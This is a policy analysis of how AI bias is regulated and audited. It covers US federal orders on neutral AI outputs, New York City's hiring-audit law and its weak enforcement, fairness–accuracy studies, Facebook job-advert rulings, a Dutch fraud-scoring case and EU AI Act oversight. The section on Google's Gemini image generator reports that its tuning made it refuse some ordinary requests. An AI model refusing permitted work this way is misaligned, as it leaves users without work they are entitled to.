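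Two other orders cover what AI systems produce. In July 2025, Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models must not favour, and it lets developers build in ideological judgements only if users ask for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and the FTC to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the December order named Colorado's first act as a law that could force models to produce false results.

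In the draft it published in July 2026, the FTC argues that people expect AI systems "to produce truthful and accurate outputs" (quoted in Reed Smith, *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services*), so a company that secretly steers a system towards some other goal deceives them. The FTC applies this even to companies trying to avoid liability under Colorado's replacement act (Consumer Finance Monitor, *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy*, 2026).

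This standard is sound for many questions. A model asked for the year of a treaty should give the right year, and a government that pays for the model may reasonably insist on it. The standard is harder to apply to requests that have no single correct answer. An official who decides which people should appear in pictures of "a surgeon" has chosen a norm, even if the official calls the choice neutral. So has an official who names one ideology as a distortion and leaves the others to be judged case by case. The purchasing rule is therefore partly an accuracy requirement and partly a norm set by government, much as Colorado's exemption for diversity was.

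The purchasing order affects only what the government buys, but the FTC's draft would apply to products sold to everyone. The EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, objects that the FTC would decide which outputs are accurate enough, and that this is itself a judgement about viewpoints. The draft lets companies steer outputs if they disclose it adequately, but the EFF argues that compulsory disclaimers make the problem worse. EPIC (2026) adds that a company does not deceive its customers by obeying a state law, and that the FTC has no power to override such laws. The Lawyers' Committee (2026), a civil-rights organisation, attributes the draft to partisan priorities rather than to any findings about consumers.

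xAI's lawsuit also sits awkwardly with the federal position, though the two are on the same side in court. To claim free-speech protection, xAI describes Grok's design as the product of its own "viewpoint-driven philosophy". If that is right, every model has a viewpoint, and a government that demands neutral ones is also asking developers to change their speech. If there is instead a neutral output that anyone could recognise, choosing it is hardly an expression of xAI's values.

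### States that still look at results

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and several states still act on unequal results. An amendment to Illinois's Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that result in illegal discrimination. Because it refers to a tool's effect, a worker does not have to prove intent. It also bans the use of zip codes as a stand-in for protected traits. California's employment regulations have applied disparate-impact rules to automated hiring systems since October 2025. A court may consider whether an employer tested for bias, how well it tested, and what it did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test, but the regulations do not specify how large a gap is acceptable. Mills reports that since October 2026, employers in Connecticut cannot defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing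 out that an automated system was involved.

These laws are narrower than Colorado's first act because they mostly concern employment and add to existing discrimination laws. New York City's audit law, by contrast, requires a test but does not forbid any particular result. A national employer that uses one tool everywhere will probably have to meet the strictest of these rules, whatever the federal agencies enforce.

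### Whether correction makes a system less accurate

The legal dispute rests on the factual claim that a developer can reduce gaps between groups only by making a system less accurate. The NCLC, which represents low-income consumers, calls this false in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, citing more than a decade of work on AI systems. But the NCLC is an advocate in the dispute, and the studies have conflicting results.

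Some corrections for unequal results have clear drawbacks. *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), by Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues, uses records from Broward County, Florida, to compare rules for deciding which defendants to detain before trial. One rule detains those with the highest estimated risk, regardless of race. The paper estimates that requiring equal detention rates for Black and white defendants instead would increase violent crime by released defendants by 9%, and that 17% of the people detained would be low-risk. For a rule that equalises false-positive rates, the estimates are 7% more violent crime and 14% of detainees low-risk.

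In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2021), Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani studied programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that could help only a limited number of people. They set a separate cut-off for each group, so that a programme would reach the same share of those in need in every group. The gaps between groups shrank substantially, and the share of chosen people who needed help hardly changed.

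The studies equalised different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Equal detention rates ignore any difference in recorded risk, while Rodolfa and colleagues took account of need. Also, when a programme has few places, many people just above and below the cut-off have similar scores, so replacing some with others reduces accuracy only slightly. But both studies set different cut-offs for different groups, so an advocate of equal treatment could reject a correction even if it didn't reduce accuracy at all.

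Other corrections improve accuracy without favouring anyone. The face-analysis companies reduced their errors on darker-skinned women and their overall errors at the same time. Corrections also do not always help the groups that discrimination laws were mainly written to protect. xAI's complaint cites a study in which Anthropic found that its Claude 2 model favoured women and non-white people in some simulated decisions. Correcting that gap would move the model towards equal treatment.

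A correction can also appear to reduce accuracy only because the records are wrong. In the firm's records, managers hired 20 of 200 applicants with career breaks. Suppose that 60 of the 200, including those 20, would have done the job well. A perfect tool would choose all 60, but a tester who compared its choices with the managers' decisions would count 40 mistakes and report 80% accuracy. A tool that copied the managers would score 100% and miss 40 good workers. Michael Wick, Swetasudha Panda and Jean-Baptiste Tristan tested this idea in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), using data to which they had added known amounts of bias. The conflict between fairness and accuracy disappeared once they judged the models against the unbiased answers. An employer has no such answers, so it cannot assume either that its own records are biased in this way or that they are free of such bias.

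The best-known example of a correction that made a system less accurate is Google's Gemini image generator, which drew Black and Asian people as Nazi-era soldiers and produced racially varied pictures of America's founders. Google said the system had also become so cautious that it refused some ordinary requests.

Federal officials have used the episode as evidence against bias correction in general, and the July 2025 order describes it without naming Google. It is better evidence against applying one correction to every request. Someone who asks for a picture of a German soldier in 1943 has specified the time and place, and Google's system overrode that information. The same tuning would not have contradicted a request for "a surgeon". No discrimination law required this tuning, since laws such as Colorado's deal with decisions about people's jobs, loans and homes.

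## What public bodies have caught and missed

A law against unequal results does little unless someone detects them, and New York City made employers responsible for doing so. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of such commercial systems.

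### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially" assist or replace a person's judgement. *§ 5-300 Definitions* in the Rules of the City of New York limits this to employers who rely only on the software's score or ranking, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule a conclusion they reached another way.

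The law can therefore cover the use of the same software at one firm but not at another. The firm with the hiring tool interviews the 320 applicants with the highest scores, so it would need an audit. It would not need one if its recruiters gave the score and the covering letter equal weight, but an applicant would have no way of checking which method they used.

The audit must compare women with men, racial and ethnic groups with one another, and combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Asian women and white men. It does not have to cover age or disability, so it would miss the preference for younger candidates that Bone and colleagues found in most of the language models they tested. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, also exempts software that searches résumé databases or invites people to apply. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment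 Decision Tools* (2023), only someone who has applied for a specific position counts as a candidate.

An employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website, or link to one. The summary gives the date, the source of the data, the results for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race the auditor did not know. At least ten business days before using such a tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use one and what the tool assesses. Applicants can ask for another form of assessment, but the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, though *Null Compliance* notes that the law does not specify whether to count violations by system, job posting or applicant.

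### How the impact ratio works

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

In the example of applicants in blue and red shoes, the tool selected 45% of the blue group and 24% of the red group. The red group's impact ratio is 24 ÷ 45, or 0.53, well below the traditional four-fifths guide of 0.8.

New York's Local Law 144 specifies how to measure bias, which the EU's draft standard leaves to developers, but it sets no limit on the gap between groups. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection tells employers that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, but reminds them that other laws forbid discrimination. The Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* include a hypothetical audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 25% of Asian women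 score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. An employer with this result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. The employer also would not have to explain what "fit" means, which someone who holds the norm view would ask first.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, which can hide a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate, but the published ratio is still 1.

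Small groups can cause false alarms. In the city's other invented audit, Native American women are the only one of 14 combinations of sex and race with an impact ratio below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, which gave them a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let an auditor omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, if the summary explains why and still gives the group's selection rate. This keeps readers from mistaking chance results for evidence of bias, but it also means the smallest groups get the least scrutiny.

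### What employers published

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. *Null Compliance* reports that the search and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Students often gave up after clicking through more than a dozen pages.

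These numbers cannot show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or may have an audit that it prefers not to publish. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers contacted them, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company had chosen not to use its tools for jobs in New York. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so the results may differ for shops or warehouses.

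Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers had chosen which results to publish. In a companion study, audit firm staff told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths guide, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The law gives employers a reason to withhold an audit, since a discrimination case that used it as evidence could cost far more than the largest possible fine, which the researchers put at $547,500 a year. One employer removed a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though it may have just stopped using the tool.

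In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, each of one tool for one kind of job. About 2% of the 500 largest US companies had posted a report.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding of nine in 386, because each audit contains many ratios and one low ratio is enough for it to count. The city's invented audit would also count, because of the low ratio for its 17 Native American women. The 53% is therefore a poor estimate of how many tools discriminate. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

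The audits also left out a great deal, as the table shows.

| Problem | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| No date of first use, which the law requires | 86% |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% |
| No job or position named | 62% |
| At least one ratio above 1, which the city's definition rules out | 54% |

Applicants whose sex or race is unknown matter most, because in several audits they outnumbered the people the auditor could classify. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the results would change if all of them belonged to one group and the tool had selected either none or all of them. For example, in the city's invented audit, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84, and there were 250 other applicants whose sex or race was unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 out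 of 640, and the ratio would fall to 0.51. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.27.

Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else. Either way, a reader who sees a ratio of 0.84 cannot be sure that the tool meets the four-fifths guide.

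Readers also often could not tell which employers' applicants the figures described. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but the rules let auditors pool records from several employers. An employer may therefore post an audit made up mostly of other firms' results. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same analyses of tools made by HireVue, a large vendor. Pooling can also hide gaps between racial groups, as it did in the pymetrics records.

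Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the city allows when there are too few real records. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores at random, which makes them roughly equal for every group, however the tool treats real people. A different auditor declared whether each tool had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool.

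Annual audits might still have revealed trends, but the researchers could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers and auditors posted the new report at the same web address, which erased the old one. DCWP keeps no public collection of the reports, so comparing them across years depends on someone outside the agency having saved a copy.

### The agency under audit

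In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's work on the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the agency's enforcement "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had examined the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. DCWP had not used its workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, although it could have done both.

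The 17 problems are possible breaches of the law's requirements, not cases of discrimination. Reviewing posted audits also cannot identify employers that failed to post a required audit. DCWP relied on complaints to find those employers, but the complaints system barely worked. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the agency.

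Even when a caller gets through, DCWP asks for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know. Complaints about discrimination, rather than a missing audit or notice, have to go to another agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights.

Mayuga (2025), then DCWP's commissioner, had told the city council six months earlier, in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints. She described its approach as "education-first". Complaining was hard, so the small number is weak evidence of how employers behaved. She defended the agency more fairly by pointing out that it was not expert in either AI or discrimination, and that the administration that gave it the law provided no new resources.

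DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. The demonstrations could make the biggest difference, because officials would see the software as well as the paperwork.

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC, took over New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) in early 2026. His AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP now has more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The city council has ordered a study of how such tools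 affect employees (New York City Council's *To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026)). A bill filed in May would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP with its own complaint portal (Hoodline, 2026).

So far the change is easier to see in the agency's resources than in cases about hiring software. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025. In February 2026 the agency sent compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies (DCWP (2026)), but the campaign targeted businesses that prey on job seekers, not their software. In August 2026 the agency's page on the law, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still included a notice that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

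### Facebook's job adverts

Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France reached a much firmer result without a special law on AI, because an outside group, Global Witness, brought them evidence. The group bought Facebook adverts in several countries that linked to real job vacancies. It asked Facebook to show them to adults in each country and to aim for clicks, but did not target them by sex. Facebook tells advertisers who has seen their adverts, so the group could read the results from its own account.

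In France, women made up 93% of the people shown the advert for preschool teachers, 86% for psychologists, 25% for pilots and 6% for mechanics. All the adverts had the same instructions, so the mix of women and men on Facebook could not explain the differences. If half the available users were women, the mechanics' advert had an impact ratio of about 0.06 for women. An audit under Local Law 144 would not have measured this, because people who have not seen an advert have not applied, so they do not count as candidates.

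The test could not disprove Meta's defence that its system targets the people most likely to be interested, since men may well click on mechanics' jobs more often. But in the EU, once complainants present facts that suggest sex discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the other side, which usually has the data. Global Witness and women's rights groups could therefore bring a case without having seen the algorithm.

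The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Meta had discriminated by sex, and France's Defender of Rights reached the same conclusion that October. The argument about interest is a weak justification because, if the system learns from past clicks, it uses a statistical norm about who applies for a job to decide who hears about it. Meta also had reason to know that it could narrow such gaps. In 2022 it had settled a US case over housing adverts by agreeing to build a system to do this, and it later extended the system to US job adverts.

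Neither European ruling is binding, and both were slow. Global Witness published its results in June 2023, 20 months before the Dutch decision and 28 months before the French one.

### When the public body runs the system

Public bodies also use such systems and may not keep track of them. In September 2026, state auditors criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its annual report that March had listed a record number of tools. The longer list is an improvement, but it still includes only the tools that agencies chose to report.

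DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, paid more to students who lived away from their parents. For about a decade, without outside checks, it used a scoring rule to decide which of them to investigate for fraud. Students scored higher if they were young, took vocational courses or lived close to their parents. Inspectors might then visit the address and question the neighbours.

The rule did not mention ethnicity or nationality. But students from migrant families were more likely to take vocational courses and to live near their parents, so DUO investigated them more often. DUO's fraud figures alone could not justify the rule, because inspectors who mostly visit vocational students will find most of their fraud cases among them.

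DUO held no data on students' migration background, so it could not detect the pattern from its own files. Lawyers noticed it because nearly all the accused students who came to them had a migration background. Journalists reported this in June 2023, and the education minister then suspended the rule. Researchers later confirmed the disparity with figures from the national statistics office, and in November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the selection had been discriminatory and unlawful. The government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

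The rule was short and simple and involved no machine learning, so any official could have read it and seen that it treated vocational students as suspects. Someone had to compare the results with information DUO did not have to learn that this also meant treating migrants' children as suspects. Many of the New York audits have the same gap, since the auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants.

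### Who found the problems

The table compares these cases with two from earlier sections, the health-care algorithm and the British police's face searches.

| Case | Who found the problem | How |
|---|---|---|
| Missing and faulty audits in New York | Students, researchers and the State Comptroller | Searched websites and rechecked the agency's work |
| Facebook job adverts | A campaign group | Bought adverts and compared who saw them |
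| Dutch student grants | Lawyers and journalists | Noticed who the accused students were |
| US health-care algorithm | University researchers | Compared scores with patients' illnesses |
| British police face searches | A public laboratory | Ran searches for 401 people |

Individual complaints to a regulator uncovered none of these problems, since each person sees only the decision about them. The Dutch lawyers are a partial exception, because they had enough student clients to recognise a pattern.

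Self-reporting did little better. Local Law 144 lets employers decide whether the law covers them and, in practice, whether anyone sees a bad result. Colorado repealed its self-reporting duties before they took effect. The British police case is more encouraging because the government commissioned the test and published the error rates.

Outsiders did best where they could see the results. Anyone with a modest budget can buy an advert on Facebook and see who views it. Testing employers takes far more work, as in Kline and colleagues' experiment with invented applications. The health-care researchers needed patients' records, which a health system can refuse to share. Outsiders have therefore exposed some systems partly because they were easier to examine, and those systems may not be the most biased.

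## What continuing oversight would have to check

Outsiders can examine only the systems they can access. A public body with legal powers could instead start with the points where bias enters a system or harms people. The evidence so far suggests seven checks.

| Check | What the checker does | Access needed | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and labels | Compares what the system predicts with what it is for | Design documents, labels, an independent record | Sector regulator, researchers |
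| Outputs when nothing is specified | Sends neutral requests and counts what comes back | An ordinary account | Anyone |
| The whole product | Tests the finished product, then its parts | Logs, instructions, cut-off scores | Regulator with power to demand them |
| Each sector of use | Runs realistic cases from that sector | Typical cases and the deployer's settings | Deployer, sector regulator |
| The same person across deployers | Counts people whom every deployer rejects | Linked records or shared test cases | Large vendor, cross-sector authority |
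| Behaviour after each update | Reruns a fixed set of cases | Notice of every change | Developer, deployer |
| Real outcomes | Follows people after the decision | Records over months or years | Groups of deployers, statistics office |

### How the checks work

Oversight would have to check the system's goal first, because every later measurement depends on it. For the hiring tool, the developer would have to write down that it predicts whom managers hired, and the firm would have to say whether that is what it wants to know. Ragnedda and Ruiu would have auditors name each proxy, explain why it represents the underlying goal, and describe what would happen without automation. Reading these documents takes fewer resources than finding an independent record to compare with the labels, such as the data on patients' illnesses that exposed the health-care algorithm's bias.

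Anyone with an account can test what a product does by default, but the result depends on how the request is worded. "Someone" and "a human being" gave opposite results in OpenAI's image generator, so a checker needs to try several phrasings and repeat each one many times. The checker also has to state which population the counts should match.

With an ordinary user account, a checker sees only the final result. It needs the company's logs and settings to learn whether a hidden layer rewrites requests, or whether a cut-off turns a small difference in scores into total exclusion. It can then enter the same case at different points in the system and see where the gap appears. This also helps establish who should fix it, since the developer, the vendor and the employer control different parts.

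Regulators can share methods between sectors more safely than results. For example, they can test for bias in both hiring and lending by changing one detail in an otherwise identical application. In emergency medicine, a doctor must also say which treatment was right before anyone can interpret a difference in the system's output.

No single deployer can detect systemic exclusion, in which every decision-maker rejects the same person. A regulator could link the records of many employers, but it would be simpler to run the same 1,000 test applications through ten employers' systems and count the applications that all ten reject. The AI Act's duties apply to individual systems, so nobody currently has to count rejections across systems.

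Checking a model after updates requires a fixed set of cases, which the checker should keep from the developer so that nobody can train the model on them. The checker also needs to know that the model has changed, which a deployer using it over the internet may not notice. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that contracts guarantee public bodies change logs, incident reports and independent testing, and specify whether the body can switch providers without losing essential data.

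Frequent testing produces false alarms. If a checker tests a model after each monthly update and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, a perfectly fair model has a 46% chance of triggering at least one in a year. A first alarm is therefore a reason to repeat the test with new cases before accusing anyone.

Real outcomes take longest to check. An employer would have to follow both the people it selected and some it would normally have rejected. Outcomes include more than the decision itself. Ragnedda and Ruiu note that a system can save an agency money by shifting the burden of delay, paperwork and appeals to applicants, and they would count that burden as part of the system's performance.

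### How many people a check needs

A statistical check on real applicants can require far more people than most employers ever see. Suppose a tool selects 45% of one group and 40% of another. The checker wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no gap. If p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, the usual formula is:

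people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The check needs 7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.24) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,530 people per group, where 7.85 follows from the chosen power and risk of false alarm. Checking eight combined groups, such as women and men from four ethnic backgrounds, would take more than 12,000 people. Comparing more groups also makes a false alarm more likely. If the checker compares seven groups with the eighth and tightens the standard to keep the overall risk at about 5%, the total rises to more than 19,000.

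Larger gaps are easier to find. Detecting the gap between the hiring tool's rates of 36% and 28% would take about 530 people per group, slightly more than the 500 women and 500 men who applied.

A small employer that receives 200 applications a year, half from women, would miss the five-point gap about nine times in ten if it tested one year's applications. It could then truthfully report that it had found no significant difference between women and men. Collecting enough applications to find the gap reliably would take more than 15 years, and the model would have changed many times by then.

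Rare groups face the same problem even at large employers. The checker needs about 750 people from the smaller group, however large the comparison group is. If the smaller group makes up 2% of applicants, the employer must collect nearly 38,000 applications. Audits are therefore least informative about the people whom the training data probably covered worst.

Testing with matched pairs of invented applications requires far fewer applications. Suppose that signalling membership of a group turns 6% of a tool's decisions against the applicant and 1% in the applicant's favour. That is also a five-point gap, but about 220 applications, each in two versions, are enough to detect it with the same power. The two versions are otherwise identical, so differences between applicants do not obscure the effect. A developer could repeat the test after each update and give the results to all its customers.

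The hiring tool would nevertheless have passed paired tests that changed only the sex on an application, because it treated women and men with the same career alike. The gap came from a career pattern that is more common among women, and only a count of real applicants, or a test that varied career breaks, would have revealed it.

A single firm may hire too few people to check outcomes on its own. Suppose 60% of recruits with unbroken careers do well in the job, compared with 50% of those who have taken a break. An employer would need about 385 recruits of each kind to detect the difference. Few firms hire that many people with career breaks, so employers would have to combine their records. Combining different jobs can hide gaps between groups, so they should combine records only for similar jobs, which reduces the number of people in each comparison.

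### Sensitive data and Article 4a

A checker cannot compare groups of real applicants without knowing who belongs to which group. Many organisations avoid recording people's ethnicity, religion or health, partly because European data-protection law treats these as special categories that need extra protection. Sex and age are not special categories, so an employer can usually compare women with men under the ordinary rules, but it needs a further legal basis to compare ethnic groups or to compare disabled applicants with others.

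The AI Act originally gave such a basis only to developers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to the makers of other systems and models. The regulation's recitals give the example of scoring tools for public permits and licences, where bias can keep some groups from public services. Article 4a has been in force since July 2026, so developers can use it to prepare for the high-risk rules that begin in December 2027.

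Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and applies up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
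- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data.

These precautions are sensible because a file that lists each applicant's religion could itself be used to discriminate. The Commission had proposed a looser test of "necessity", but the Council and Parliament insisted on strict necessity, according to Cuatrecasas. European data-protection authorities had recommended the stricter test in January 2026 (National Law Review).

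But the conditions make some checks harder. The ban on access by other parties could, if read literally, prevent an employer from sharing data on its applicants' ethnicity with an outside auditor. It would also stop ten employers from pooling such data to see whom they all reject. They may have to exchange only anonymous totals, which cannot show whether the same person was rejected by all of them. The deletion rule protects applicants, but it can leave a deployer without the data it needs to repeat the test after the next update.

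In the Dutch student-grant case, DUO never had to collect students' migration background, because researchers compared its decisions with figures from the national statistics office. If such an office can supply anonymous totals, an agency may not need to hold sensitive data, and under the first condition it may not be allowed to.

Article 4a states that it creates no new duty for deployers to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems will have to look for it under Article 10, but an employer that does not want to know how its decisions vary by ethnicity can choose not to use the permission in Article 4a.

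### Monitoring after sale

The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale, following a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission was originally going to set a compulsory template for the plan. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that each developer can fit monitoring to its own organisation. According to Cooley, mid-sized companies will also get extra flexibility in their monitoring.

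Flexibility is reasonable because a face-recognition system and a loan model fail in different ways, but it again leaves the developer to decide what to look for. The maker of the hiring tool could monitor crashes and whether scores still match managers' choices without learning that no applicant with a career break reaches an interview, because only the employer has those results. A useful plan would therefore specify which totals employers send back, for which groups and how often.

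The exemption for older systems applies here too, and the Omnibus makes clear that it covers a whole type and model. A developer that sells one copy of a hiring tool before December 2027 can therefore keep selling the same tool to new customers after that date. This gives the developer a reason to leave a flawed design unchanged, because a major correction would bring the tool under the full rules.

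### What equality bodies can obtain

Under Article 77 of the AI Act, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can request documents from the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. This authority must supply any documentation kept under the Act that they need for their work, and must get it from the developer or deployer if necessary. The amended text in RGPD's *Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights and cooperation with market surveillance authorities* also lets the equality body ask the authority to organise a technical test if the documents are not enough. The equality body must be closely involved in the test.

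Such powers could have helped with Facebook's job adverts. The Dutch and French equality bodies ruled against Meta without documents on how its system worked, because the law shifted the burden of proof. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that target job adverts, so once the rules apply, an equality body could ask what Meta's system predicts, which groups Meta tested and what it found.

For very large platforms, the request would presumably go to the Commission's AI Office, which the Omnibus put in charge of AI systems built into such platforms. The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, appoint outside auditors, and order the company to explain its systems and give access to them. If the company refuses, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

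Article 77 still makes equality bodies depend on how quickly another authority acts. That authority must pass on documents "without undue delay" and arrange tests within "a reasonable time", but neither phrase sets a deadline. The Omnibus leaves intact any power equality bodies already have to question companies directly, though. The documents may also be uninformative, since a developer that never measured its tool's effects on a group will have no results to hand over.

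### One regulator or several

Governments can organise these checks in at least four ways, and each suits some checks better than others.

| Design | Best placed to check | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| One cross-sector authority | Shared models, hidden layers, the same person across deployers | Whether a goal makes sense in a specialised field |
| Sector regulators with a coordinator | Goals, sector tests, real outcomes | Faults in a model that several sectors share |
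| Market surveillance | The product, its documents and its updates | Deployers' choices and later effects on people |
| Public register of government systems | Which systems exist and what they are for | Anything that requires a test |

Britain relies on sector regulators to oversee AI, with no strong coordinator. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI and none deals only with it. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the resulting law "patchy and confused" and warned that its gaps will leave some people harmed by AI without redress.

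The committee's September 2026 report also criticises British law for applying mainly once somebody uses a system, and for giving developers "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the deployers who buy from them. A small employer may therefore carry the legal risk for a model it cannot inspect, while the developer, which is best able to find faults, has less reason to look for them. Colorado's new act bars such transfers. In England and Wales, a panel of legal experts published guidance in July on who is liable when AI causes unintended harm, but it does not bind courts (Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026)).

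British regulators also cannot test a system before its release or block one that is too risky, according to the committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Developers cooperate with the government's AI Security Institute only voluntarily. The committee wants a single independent AI authority with legal powers to monitor harms, set codes of practice and impose sanctions. The committee would also require everyone in the supply chain to take precautions in proportion to their role and the risk, and require advance approval for some high-risk systems. The government had two months to answer the report's 20 recommendations (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

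A single authority would give people one place to complain, avoiding the confusion New Yorkers faced when they called the city's hotline about hiring software. But powers alone would not be enough. The regulators who gave evidence to the committee in February asked for closer cooperation and more money, and a new body would need many of the same specialists.

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that their checks need no new agency, because governments can add them to existing impact assessments, purchasing reviews and public records. This is convincing for goals and sector tests, since a financial regulator already knows what a loan decision is for, but less so for shared models. No sector regulator can see that employers, lenders and landlords are rejecting the same people, and it would be wasteful for 13 regulators to retest one model after every update. A central technical team could do that work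 for all of them if it had the legal power to obtain data.

The EU relies mainly on market surveillance. National authorities can monitor systems remotely and obtain documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. This gives them more access than any of the outside researchers had. But the approach comes from product safety, where manufacturers usually make the important choices before sale. Much of the hiring tool's harm came from the cut-off the employer set, which the developer's file may not mention.

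The EU's division of work can also split oversight of a single model. If a vendor builds a hiring tool on another company's model, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. If the model's developer sells its own hiring tool, the AI Office supervises both. If a bank builds a loan system on the same model, the financial supervisor generally oversees that system. These bodies will find a fault that affects all three products only if they compare their findings. The Omnibus requires them to cooperate and gives the AI Office up to four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a suspected breach.

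Nobody can test a system they have not heard of, so oversight first needs a register of the systems in use. New York City agencies must report every year on tools that use machine learning or predictive analytics in decisions affecting the public. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) counts 86 tools at 19 agencies for 2025, up from 31 at 11 agencies in 2022. Some of that growth may reflect better reporting.

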